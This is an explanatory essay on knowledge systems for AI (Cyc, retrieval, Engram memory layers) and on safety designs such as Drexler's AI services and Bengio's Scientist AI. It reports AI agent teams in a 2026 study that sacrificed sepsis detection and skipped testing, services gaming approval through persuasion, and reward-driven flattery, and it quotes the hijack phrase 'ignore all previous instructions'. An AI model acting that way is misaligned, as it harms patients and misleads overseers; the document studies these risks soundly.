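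Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to let doctors use ordinary English to search for patients suitable for clinical studies, and see why the program had chosen each one. But Liu finds no evidence that Cyc reached general intelligence, and thinks Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research because it was a closed system. Other methods took over much of the work Lenat had planned for it. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) lists translation, speech understanding and information retrieval among the original uses of Cyc that have since seen great progress, much of it from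 neural networks.

### Could a language model write the rules?

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that language models and Cyc should be combined. Language models were fluent and covered an enormous range of subjects, but they made things up and could not show where an answer came from. Cyc could show its reasoning but had too little knowledge and handled English poorly. They proposed that a language model draft new rules from text and that Cyc check whether it could already prove or disprove them. Cyc could also draw further conclusions from a model's output, check the model's claims, and generate billions of common-sense statements for training future models.

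The most interesting example Lenat and Marcus give did not need a language model. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, but many of the links were probably coincidences. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of known biological steps that could explain it. One chain led from a mutation through a nearby gene, a protein and a reaction to early osteoporosis, and implied that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D. Researchers could check such predictions in the patient database. This is close to what Drexler has in mind, because Cyc combined known facts into a conclusion that no single source contained and showed every step. Lenat and Marcus do not say how many of the explanations were right.

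The rest of the combination was still a plan, and its first step went badly. The Cyc team asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write a question in Cyc's formal language about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked almost right, but it had the date touching the object instead of the person. Language models have since become far better at writing formal code, so drafting rules should cost much less than it cost Cycorp. Checking the rules is still hard, because a correctly formed rule can be false.

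### Looking it up before answering

Most current systems that give language models outside knowledge store it as ordinary text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program splits documents into passages, computes an embedding for each passage and stores them in an index. When a user asks a question, the program computes the question's embedding and fetches the passages whose embeddings are nearest to it. A second, slower model may reorder these passages by relevance. The program then adds the best ones to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer with links to the passages.

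Research systems of this kind date from about 2020, and by 2022 one of them, RETRO, could draw on trillions of words and word fragments. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe such stores as editable because a model can use new information from them without expensive retraining. They also mention methods that change a single fact directly in a network's weights without retraining. Unlike a network's weights, a text store lets the editor read the entry and its source before changing it.

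Links to sources are less reliable than they look. Lenat and Marcus retell the story of a doctor who asked ChatGPT for a reference and got one with a real journal, the names of real authors and an article that did not exist. A program that takes its links from an index can't invent an article this way, but the link shows only which passage the program gave to the model. Suppose a passage says that a drug raised the risk of bleeding in patients with kidney disease, and the answer leaves out the kidney disease. The source is real but doesn't support the broader claim. The same error can occur when the kidney disease is mentioned only in the previous passage, which the program did not fetch. The model may also answer from its weights and attach a passage on the same subject. To catch such errors, someone has to open the source and compare it with the answer.

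Drexler cites OpenAI's Deep Research as a good example of what AI can do with outside information. It searches the web repeatedly, reasons about what it finds and writes reports that he considers credible. But it chooses its own searches over many steps, which already makes it something of an agent. It also leaves no shared store behind, so the research has to be repeated when another user asks a similar question.

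Plain retrieval works poorly when the answer to a question is spread over many documents. If a user asks what 400 case reports have in common, for example, the passages closest to the question may come from only five of them. Some developers therefore use a knowledge graph, which records things and the relations between them. A language model processes the documents beforehand and extracts entries such as "diclofenac, interacts with, apixaban", and the retrieval program can then follow the links between entries. Microsoft's GraphRAG also summarises groups of closely linked entries in advance. RAPTOR, a related system, summarises clusters of passages, then summarises the summaries, to build a tree.

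*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compares these and several other graph systems with plain retrieval. Whether a graph is worth building depends on the questions users ask. It takes extra work to build, and the language model can make mistakes in building it. That work is wasted if most users want a single fact that one passage already states, but it makes more sense when many users will ask questions that require connecting the same documents.

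The prepared summaries are the part closest to Drexler's proposal, since the system does some analysis once and stores the result. But a summary only condenses its sources, so copies of one report can still look like independent sources that agree.

### A memory inside the network

Other researchers still store the knowledge as numbers, but in a separate part of the network. An ordinary network uses nearly all of its weights for every word. A memory layer adds a very large table of embeddings, and the network reads only a few rows at a time, so the table can grow without much extra computation.

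Finding the right rows quickly is difficult. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by splitting each row's address into two halves. With two lists of 1,000 half-addresses, the network can reach a million rows after a few thousand comparisons. A model with 12 ordinary layers and one memory performed better than one with 24 ordinary layers, and ran twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to memories of 128 billion numbers. The resulting models did better than ordinary ones that used more than twice as much computation, with the largest gains on factual questions.

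In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University published a simpler design called Engram (Cheng et al.). At each point in a text, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fixed formula turns each of these short phrases into row numbers in the table, so the same phrase always leads to the same rows. The network then compares the contents of those rows with what it has computed from the rest of the text, and produces a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the retrieved content it uses. That number falls towards zero if the content doesn't fit the context.

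Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, the standard design for large models, which contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. To make the Engram model, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts and used the freed parameters for a memory. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used the same amount of computation per token and trained on the same text. A third model had a memory about three times as large. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

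| Test | No memory | With memory | Larger memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The memory raised the reasoning score by five points but the trivia score by only two, though one would expect it to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the memory frees the network's first layers for other work. An ordinary model needs about six layers to get from the word "Wales" to the person Diana, Princess of Wales, whereas the Engram model already has the phrase in memory. Its fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without a memory. This is good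 evidence for Drexler's view that networks waste capacity on storing details.

A second experiment supports his idea of separating knowledge from skill. When the researchers switched off the memory in a trained model, it kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on tests of reading comprehension. The network had never trained without its memory, so the fall in factual scores may be exaggerated. Even so, the ability to read a text evidently lies mostly outside the memory. The separation can only go so far, because models did worse when the memory took most of the parameters that are idle at any moment. The best results came from giving it about a fifth to a quarter of them.

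The model's prediction errors also fell steadily as the table grew from about 258,000 rows to 10 million. In a separate test, storing a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, which costs far less than the memory on AI chips, slowed the system by less than 3 per cent. But each result for a larger table came from a new training run, so the trend in errors provides little evidence about a store that people and programs keep adding to after training.

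Engram also fits Drexler's other requirements poorly, and its design is closer to a better set of weights than to a library. Its rows don't record where their contents came from. Unrelated phrases can share a row, so editing it to correct one fact might disturb another.

### Predicting ideas instead of words

Drexler also wants machines to reason in latent space, and he cites Large Concept Models as a sign of progress. Meta introduced the first one in December 2024, and *The Future of AI* (2025) explores their potential. A Large Concept Model turns each sentence into an embedding, predicts the embedding of the next sentence and turns that back into words, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next token. The embeddings aren't tied to any one language, so the same prediction can come out in English or Swahili.

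The approach has difficulty when a text could continue in more than one way. A case report might continue with "she recovered" or "she died". A model that predicts words can give each a probability, but a model that must name one point in a continuous space may pick a point between the two, which may not mean anything. One solution is to have the model choose from a fixed list of concepts. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) presents such a system, ConceptLM, which predicts concepts that each cover several tokens. With two, six and ten concept layers, its average score over nine tests rose by 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 points. Its advantage in predicting text grew as the training passages became longer, up to 2,048 tokens. These gains are modest for an idea meant to replace words as the medium of machine thought. Both kinds of model also discard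 their embeddings once they have written the text, so neither accumulates knowledge across tasks.

### How much of a large knowledge model exists?

By late 2026, most of the parts exist in some form, but in different systems.

| Part | Nearest working example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claims linked to sources | RAG, Cyc | In RAG, assurance that the source supports the claim |
| Facts that people can correct | RAG, Cyc, MYCIN | Automatic revision of everything that relied on the old fact, at large scale |
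| Knowledge stored as embeddings | Memory layers, Engram | Sources, and entries that people can edit separately |
| Reasoning in latent space | Large Concept Models, ConceptLM | A store that lasts |
| New conclusions with their steps | Cyc | Broad coverage without hand-written rules |
| Conclusions that later work builds on | Parts of Cyc, GraphRAG, RAPTOR | Tests against independent evidence, and proof that quality rises over time |

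The last row matters most, because Drexler presents cumulative synthesis as the main thing a knowledge model would add to RAG. Cyc does a little of it. A program could work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way by following a long chain of places, each inside the next. Cyc instead works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, so it can look up the answer in one step. This is safe because anything inside one place is also inside whatever contains that place, but few other relations carry over so reliably.

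If a store of ordinary knowledge simply saved its own conclusions, errors would build up in it as they do over a long argument. Suppose that 98 per cent of the claims in a store are right, that each new conclusion needs two of them, and that the reasoning is right 98 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the conclusion, about 94 per cent of the first conclusions will be right (0.98 × 0.98²). Conclusions drawn from pairs of those will be right about 87 per cent of the time, and those in the next round about 74 per cent.

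Drexler's filtering stage might remove errors faster than the reasoning adds them. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a system the same sources, letting only one store its conclusions over many rounds, and comparing how well the copies answer new questions when both use the same total resources. None of the systems described here has passed such a test.

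## Can many bounded AI services replace one general agent?

A store of knowledge can't design a bridge, though it can inform the design. For work of that kind, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a growing collection of AI services that together could do anything a general agent could. Drexler calls this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

### What makes a service bounded

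An AI service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text. To translate a contract well, the system might need deep knowledge of law, history and chemistry. But more computers or protection from being switched off would not improve the page it is working on, so the task gives it no reason to seek either.

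Drexler argues that optimising an AI system for a narrow job limits what else it can do, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. He is replying to the many people who worry about advanced AI and see strong optimisation as the source of the danger. If developers score a translation service on quality and subtract points for computation, training should remove whatever does not help with translating, including any long-range planning. But the argument depends on what the score measures. A company could instead optimise the service for how much its customers spend over five years, and then long-range planning would help.

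### General ability without a general system

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a latent space, with each service covering part of it. A program could turn a request into an embedding and send the request to the nearest suitable service. The shopping company Alibaba already uses this kind of search to recommend products, with billions of items and customers.

Some requests will fall outside what any existing service can do. A service that builds services would then adapt an existing one, combine several or train a new one. This is slow the first time, but the resulting service can handle similar requests afterwards. A collection that can do this for any new task has general intelligence, even if no single member has it. In Drexler's usage, "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) means much the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

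CAIS allows for agents. Someone may want a system that drives a car, for example, and Drexler treats such agents as products with stable, limited jobs. But he sees no need for an agent that has every ability, rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world.

### Recursive improvement without a self

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually imagined a single agent improving itself. Drexler accepts that AI could speed up its own development without any obvious limit, but he thinks the improvement would happen across a research process with many separate parts.

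AI research includes inventing training methods, searching for better network designs, preparing tests and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. As services take them over, progress in one helps the others:

1. One service finds a cheaper way to train networks.
2. Developers use the method to train a better chip-design service.
3. The new chips speed up the search for the next training method.

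If each round of improvement made research 10 per cent faster (an invented figure), ten rounds would make it about 2.6 times as fast (1.1¹⁰). The collection of services improves recursively without any system modifying itself, because each version stays fixed after training and other services build its successor.

Self-driving cars already improve in this way. Tesla collects experience from its whole fleet, trains a new version centrally and sends it to every car, instead of having each car learn from its own trips. Drexler points out that a car learning alone could not compete, because it would see so little of the road. Separating training from driving also helps with safety, since engineers can test a version that will not change once it is in use.

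People would set the aims of the research, judge its products and watch for trouble. Drexler argues that they can do this from outside the research loop without slowing it down. But if a round of research took only a day, people would have to rely on other services to tell them what had changed.

In the discussion of Shah's (2019) summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, one reader asked whether a service that creates services could itself be bounded. It probably could be for a single task, such as building a translator, because the work ends when the translator is delivered. An instruction to keep improving a company's AI has no such endpoint, so someone would have to divide it into projects with their own limits.

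### One bridge, many services

Drexler uses engineering design as a test case because it seems to require a dangerous kind of agent. A design system must model the world, make plans and talk to people. He breaks the work into steps that separate services could perform. The table applies his approach to an invented town that needs a new road bridge.

| Service | What it delivers | How a long-term goal could return |
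|---|---|---|
| Interview | A specification covering span, traffic, flood level and budget | The operator rewards specifications that lead to larger contracts |
| Design, by three competing services | Three candidate bridges | Training rewards designs that win approval |
| Testing | Simulations of heavy traffic, wind and floods | The operator replaces testers that delay projects |
| Criticism | A list of flaws, such as a pier that would worsen flooding upstream | Critics and designers share a bonus for completed bridges |
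| Reporting | A comparison of costs, risks and road closures | Training rewards reports whose advice the council follows |
| Construction planning | A schedule and orders within the approved budget | The task becomes "get the bridge built", with power to seek more money |
| Monitoring | Sensor readings and warnings for an engineer | The service receives a 100-year target and power to order repairs |

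The town's officials check the specification before design begins. Later, the council and its engineer choose one of the three proposed bridges or reject them all. The bridge may have to last a century, but only people are responsible for that aim. Each AI service used before construction takes hours or weeks to produce a result that others can inspect, and monitoring can run as a series of short jobs.

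Depending on how they are rewarded, the design services could easily acquire the goal of getting their designs approved. Suppose that a design would be worth 10 points to the town if built, and that the council has a 50 per cent chance of approving it. If training rewards the expected result, the design scores 5. A more persuasive presentation that raised the chance to 90 per cent would lift the score to 9 without changing the design. Drexler would instead score the design on its value if the council chose it, which is 10 either way, so persuasion would not raise the score. He warns that competition may still favour the persuasive version, because companies sell what customers like.

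Another danger is that people stop making the choices. Drexler expects AI to take over decisions that must be made quickly, as in missile defence and financial trading. He sees less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people a list of excellent options. Sceptics reply that a person who approves whatever an AI adviser suggests is like a company board that meets twice a year while the chief executive runs the business. In the bridge example, the council's choice matters only if the members can understand how the designs differ and have time to send them back.

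### One model for every job

In 2019 Drexler expected AI services to differ quite a lot internally. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, and he found it hard to imagine one system generalising across all human knowledge. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compared AI services to ordinary software. Asking a service that runs election campaigns to design a rocket would be like asking Photoshop to run a spreadsheet.

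Large language models soon made this picture look dated. Developers now train a foundation model once on very broad data and then adapt it to many jobs, which is much less wasteful than training every service from scratch. As a made-up example, suppose it costs $100 million to train a separate system for each of 1,000 tasks, or $100 billion in total. If a foundation model costs $10 billion and each adaptation costs $5 million, the total is $15 billion, and the next task costs $5 million instead of $100 million. Automation could also arrive more suddenly than CAIS suggests, because one expensive model makes many tasks cheap to automate at about the same time.

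Drexler revised his account in 2023. He admitted that he had envisioned specialised systems and had not foreseen how language models would develop, but he thought the abstract model still fitted well. In his view, a general model makes specialisation easier, since a prompt or some extra training can turn it into a translator or a programmer. A company that only needs translation can also save money by running a smaller, specialised version.

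He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that companies would probably build them. He agreed that the breadth of language models had significantly weakened, though not defeated, his argument that putting every ability into one system would be needlessly complex. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an organised group of task-focused systems. One critic answered that such an agent would be enormously valuable to an owner who wanted it to make money with little supervision.

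The revision keeps the definition of a service, which never required separate training, but weakens the case for safety. A translator trained from scratch on translation might be unable to plan a fraud, but a language model instructed to translate still has that ability. Its safety therefore depends on its instructions, its permissions and any further training.

Shared models also make it harder for services to check one another. Suppose each of five critics has a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw in a bridge. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But suppose the critics are copies of one foundation model, and 5 per cent of flaws are ones the model cannot recognise. At least one flaw in 20 will get past them, however many copies the town adds. Drexler calls for critics with different training and knowledge, but training several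 sufficiently different foundation models is expensive.

### Would an integrated agent do better?

Shah expects modular systems to come first for any given task. Integrated ones would gradually replace them once developers have enough data and computing power, because training a whole system together, or end to end, tends to improve its performance. In the bridge example, the interview service might omit from the specification that residents dislike a pier near the old mill, and the design services would then have no access to that information. A system trained end to end could learn to pass on whatever matters to the final design, including information nobody thought to put in a form.

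In an email exchange that Shah published, Drexler replied that people find integrated agents more flexible and efficient because of an "illusion of simplicity". An agent that designs bridges must still interpret requests, generate designs and test them, even if these steps are hidden in an opaque box. He is right that the steps remain, but this doesn't show that separate services would do them as well, because steps inside the box can exchange far more information than services that pass each other documents.

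Shah points out that an integrated system may be opaque and still have a bounded job, such as producing one design by Friday. If end-to-end training becomes the dominant approach, people can no longer inspect each step, but the system does not necessarily acquire long-term goals.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a sceptical blog post based partly on conversations with Drexler, describes a trade-off in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A service that only calculates the load on a beam is easy to check, but a town would need thousands of such services and something intelligent to coordinate them. A service that designs a whole bridge needs little coordination but is nearly as hard to check as an agent.

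Services could also make agents easier to build. Drexler accepts this and hopes that people will already have strong AI defences by the time dangerous agents appear. In the discussion under Shah's summary, a reader asked why developers would wait to build an agent when they could connect the services into one as soon as the services existed. Shah suggested that Drexler sees little to gain from doing so, because the agent would not be much more capable than the services. Drexler's concessions in 2023 make that answer less convincing.

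### When the collection acts as an agent

Even if nobody builds an agent on purpose, the services might behave like one, as in the example of the hospital whose programs together steered towards lower costs. Drexler denies that they must. Game theory shows that a group of rational agents need not pursue any single goal, and a customer can ask one service to check another's work, which would be impossible if they were one system. Yet he writes that there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents, and that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended.

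Selection is one way a group of bounded services could come to act as if it had a goal. Suppose a company uses such services to design and test bridges, and after each of 50 bridges, it replaces the services that caused trouble. It drops designers whose proposals failed, testers that caused delays and critics that upset clients. The remaining services will be good at getting bridges approved, though none of them plans beyond its own job and nobody wrote that goal down. Such a group is less adaptable than an agent that plans, because it responds to a new obstacle only after another round of replacements.

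### Have compound systems proved Drexler right?

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler writes that AI systems made of several components have become dominant. He compares a good AI system to an institution in which some groups propose plans, others choose among them, others carry out limited tasks and others assess the results. He argues that products described as agentic mostly organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own, and he concludes that AI has developed in the direction his framework anticipated.

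His direct evidence that compound systems dominate is a February 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that such systems increasingly produced the best results. The statement came almost two years before his essay. It is also about how many parts a system has, not whether the parts are bounded or whether people choose between their proposals.

For the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a compound, orchestrated system that divides work into roles much as Drexler recommends, but every component is an agent. The system runs on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit from the AI company Anthropic. A single file specifies each agent's model, role, tools, initial tasks and the other agents it can contact. Each agent uses its tools to work through a queue of tasks and messages, then starts again when something new arrives. The agents usually have permission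 to run code and change files, and no person has to approve their actions.

Drexler was right that developers would combine components and give them specialised roles. The components were often copies of one general model, which he did not expect in 2019. Whether the arrangement makes AI safer depends on the limits developers place on each component, and the 2026 essay offers no measurements of that.

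### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Srinivasan and colleagues measured how dividing work affects safety. In one experiment, they asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and other times a team did. In the basic team, a manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a different agent, all running on the same model.

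The experiment tested which of two goals the agents would sacrifice when no program could meet both. The instructions required a program that caught at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating *n* of the 100 test patients cost an average of 500 + 35*n* dollars per patient. Since 28 of the patients had sepsis, the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

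With all five models, teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. It was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 for the remaining two. More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps, however. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

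Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice harm to patients, and to try to fix the harm when they noticed it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

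This is awkward for CAIS because a service is bounded only if it keeps to its assigned task. An agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it saw a problem would be harder to control. But if every agent keeps to its own part, there may be nobody checking whether the whole program lets patients die.

Review did not reliably solve the problem, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for dangers in the whole system. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably solve it either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. It also worked on the news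 recommender for every model but one, for which it closed only part of the gap.

In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. Teams scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent when both used Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, and the gap was smaller with most of the other models. With an independent ethics lead, the Opus 4.1 team scored higher than the single agent.

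The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its teams differ from what Drexler proposes. The reviewers were copies of the model that had done the work, while he wants critics with different training that compete to find faults. He also wants people to choose between alternatives, which no one did in the study. Even so, the results suggest that a collection of services needs someone who is responsible for the whole. For the bridge, this could be a licensed engineer with the power to reject any part of the design and order new tests. An AI system could also do the job, but it would need to understand the entire project and have the power to change any part of it. It would then have much of the breadth and power of the general agent that CAIS is supposed to make unnecessary.

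## How would a Scientist AI predict without goals of its own?

Drexler's collection of services needs a checker that understands the whole project, but a general agent is a risky choice. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a checker that knows a great deal and has no goals. His Scientist AI would estimate the probability of statements such as "this action will injure someone". Ordinary program code would use the estimates to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also proposes using the Scientist AI to suggest and weigh hypotheses for researchers in fields such as medicine and climate science.

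Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system. It started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million after a Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Its main technical paper has 16 authors, ten of them from LawZero.

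### Two ways to pick up a goal by accident

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that arises in training though no designer specified it. It could arise through imitation, because people write to persuade, sell, flatter or protect themselves, and a network that learns to continue their text learns how they do it. It could also arise through reward, when developers train a model to give answers that people approve of. The design uses contextualization to address imitation and consequence-invariance to address reward.

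The parts of the system have changed names since Bengio's February 2025 paper on superintelligent agents. That version had a world model, which produced theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which used the theories to answer questions. The July 2026 version has a Predictor, which assigns probabilities, and an Explainer, which suggests what to consider. The Predictor's network now holds most of the system's knowledge of the world, and the Explainer extracts the parts relevant to a question.

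### Keeping "X is true" apart from "someone said X"

Contextualization rewrites the training text before training starts. A program would store direct measurements, proved theorems, and the outputs of executed code as facts. It would store everything else as a communication act, a record that a particular source made a statement at a particular time and place.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website carried the sentence "Diclofenac is safe for people who take apixaban." An ordinary language model trained on the page learns to write such sentences. The contextualized record would be that the chain's website carried this sentence in 2025, which is true even if the sentence is false. Whether diclofenac is safe for these patients becomes a latent variable, which the system cannot observe and has to infer from the records that the variable would help explain.

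Suppose the system starts with even odds that the combination is safe. A chain that sells diclofenac might publish the sentence with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, so seeing it raises the probability of safety only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. A hospital's counts of bleeds are four times as likely if the combination is unsafe, so adding them lowers the odds of safety from 3:2 to 3:8, a probability of about 27 per cent. A user could then ask for the probability that the chain's website describes the combination as safe, which is close to 100 per cent, or the probability that it is safe, which is 27 per cent.

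If people flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a language model would become more likely to repeat it, but Fornasiere and colleagues expect a contextualized system to learn more only about the people who write such things. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes a similar argument about attempts to hijack a chatbot with the words "ignore all previous instructions". The Predictor would treat those words as a record that somebody wrote them, not as a command.

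The line between facts and communication acts is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Scientists inferred both from many measurements. But Bengio and colleagues also treat scientists' theories as communication acts, so that the system can doubt the current consensus. Someone therefore has to decide which conclusions are settled enough to enter as facts.

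Published measurements raise the same problem, because a table in a medical journal is, strictly speaking, a claim by the people who published it. If the program files the numbers from a fabricated trial as facts, the Predictor will treat them as certain. But if it files all published numbers as claims, few facts remain outside mathematics and computing. The paper recommends checks for suspicious records but does not settle which records should count as facts.

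### What the Predictor computes

The Predictor works only with statements that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies. "Hello!" does not, though "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" does. Given a statement, the Predictor returns a probability that should come close to the Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

- y is the statement in question, such as "this patient will have a bleed within a year".
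- x is the context, which the system takes as given, such as "she takes apixaban and diclofenac".
- Dₙ is the training dataset of n contextualized records.
- P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data.
- Pₙ is the posterior, the probabilities after the system has taken all n records into account.
- Q is the Predictor, which approximates Pₙ.

One way to understand the formula is to imagine every way the world could be, each with a weight from the prior, and then discard the worlds that conflict with the records or the context. The posterior is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to worlds where y is true.

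The prior favours simple explanations. In the usual version, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. If two theories have equal weight after the evidence is counted, the Predictor averages their predictions. If the patient's risk is 90 per cent under one theory and 30 per cent under the other, it predicts 60 per cent. A human scientist might want to run an experiment to find out which theory is right, but Fornasiere and colleagues point out that their system would have no drive to do so.

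Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest in the narrow sense that its answer depends on the prior, the data and the computing power available, not on the effects the answer will have. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly because there are too many possible worlds. Developers would instead train a neural network with a scoring rule that gives the best score only when the network's answers match the posterior. The paper requires such a rule but does not give a finished one.

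### How the Explainer helps

A network's immediate answer can be poor, just as a mathematician's hunch about a conjecture is less reliable than a judgement made after seeing a sketch of the proof. The Explainer supplies the equivalent of that sketch by proposing intermediate statements, which the Predictor scores.

For the patient with back pain, the Explainer might propose "her kidneys work poorly". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, and puts the risk of a bleed at 0.4 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The combined answer is

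0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19.

If the network's immediate answer was 0.30, its probabilities contradict one another, and training can push them towards agreement without anyone finding out what happened to the patient. In practice, the system would try several sets of intermediate statements and average the results. It could also show the statements to the user as an explanation.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer does not have to be as neutral as the Predictor. It can offer misleading arguments because the Predictor evaluates each step. This would be right if the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, since the sum above would then be the same for any intermediate statement, but a real network's probabilities will not be. If the statement "she takes a medicine that protects the stomach" led to an estimate of 0.14 instead of 0.19, an Explainer that tended to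 choose such statements would lower the estimate without proposing anything false. The Explainer's training therefore needs nearly as much care as the Predictor's.

### Training without rewards for results

Consequence-invariance is the rule that no training signal may depend on the effects of the system's deployed outputs. Most chatbots break it because their developers use reinforcement learning on human ratings. If 80 per cent of raters approve of "Yes, that's fine" and 50 per cent approve of "That combination can cause bleeding", training moves the model towards the reassuring answer, true or not, because of its effect on readers. The Predictor's score would depend only on a fixed set of records and the prior, so pleasing the reader would not raise it.

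The rule excludes any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a version of the Predictor because of its consequences, whether actual or forecast. This includes choosing between trained versions by what happened after deployment. Suppose a hospital uses two versions for a month each and keeps the one whose patients had fewer bleeds. A version could be kept because it exaggerated the danger of every painkiller and scared doctors off prescribing them. Over many rounds, the hospital would be selecting for answers that change what doctors do. Under the rule, it must compare the versions on the training records alone.

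The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. The hospital can also add its records of bleeds to the dataset for a later training run as evidence about the drugs, but it must not use them to score the version that gave the advice.

An organisation would find this rule hard to follow. A company that sold two versions and dropped the one customers complained about would break it, even if it never changed the training code. Governments that fund LawZero will also want to know whether its system did any good. They can safely use the answer to decide whether to continue the programme, but not to decide which trained version to keep.

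Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If two futures are equally likely given the same past, training must treat a Predictor the same way as its counterpart with those futures swapped wherever they appear in the questions.

Their example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The published prediction sets the chance of a step to the right, anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. Left and right are mirror images, so if a Predictor's answers follow that symmetry and it pushes the counter right from 5, it must push it left from −5. It cannot drive the counter to 10 from every starting point, but it could still drive it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has, and the authors concede that the property is difficult to test from outside. The rule alone also does not resolve other difficulties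 caused by predictions that change what they predict.

### Deciding whether to release an answer

The scaffold around the Predictor controls what the system outputs. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the chance of a harm that the designers have specified, both if the answer is released and if nothing is. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction".

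The guardrail measures added risk in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If releasing an answer raises the predicted chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the rise is

ln(0.005/0.995) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −5.29 + 6.91 ≈ 1.6.

With a threshold of 1, the system abstains. The same threshold gives less comfortable results for common harms.

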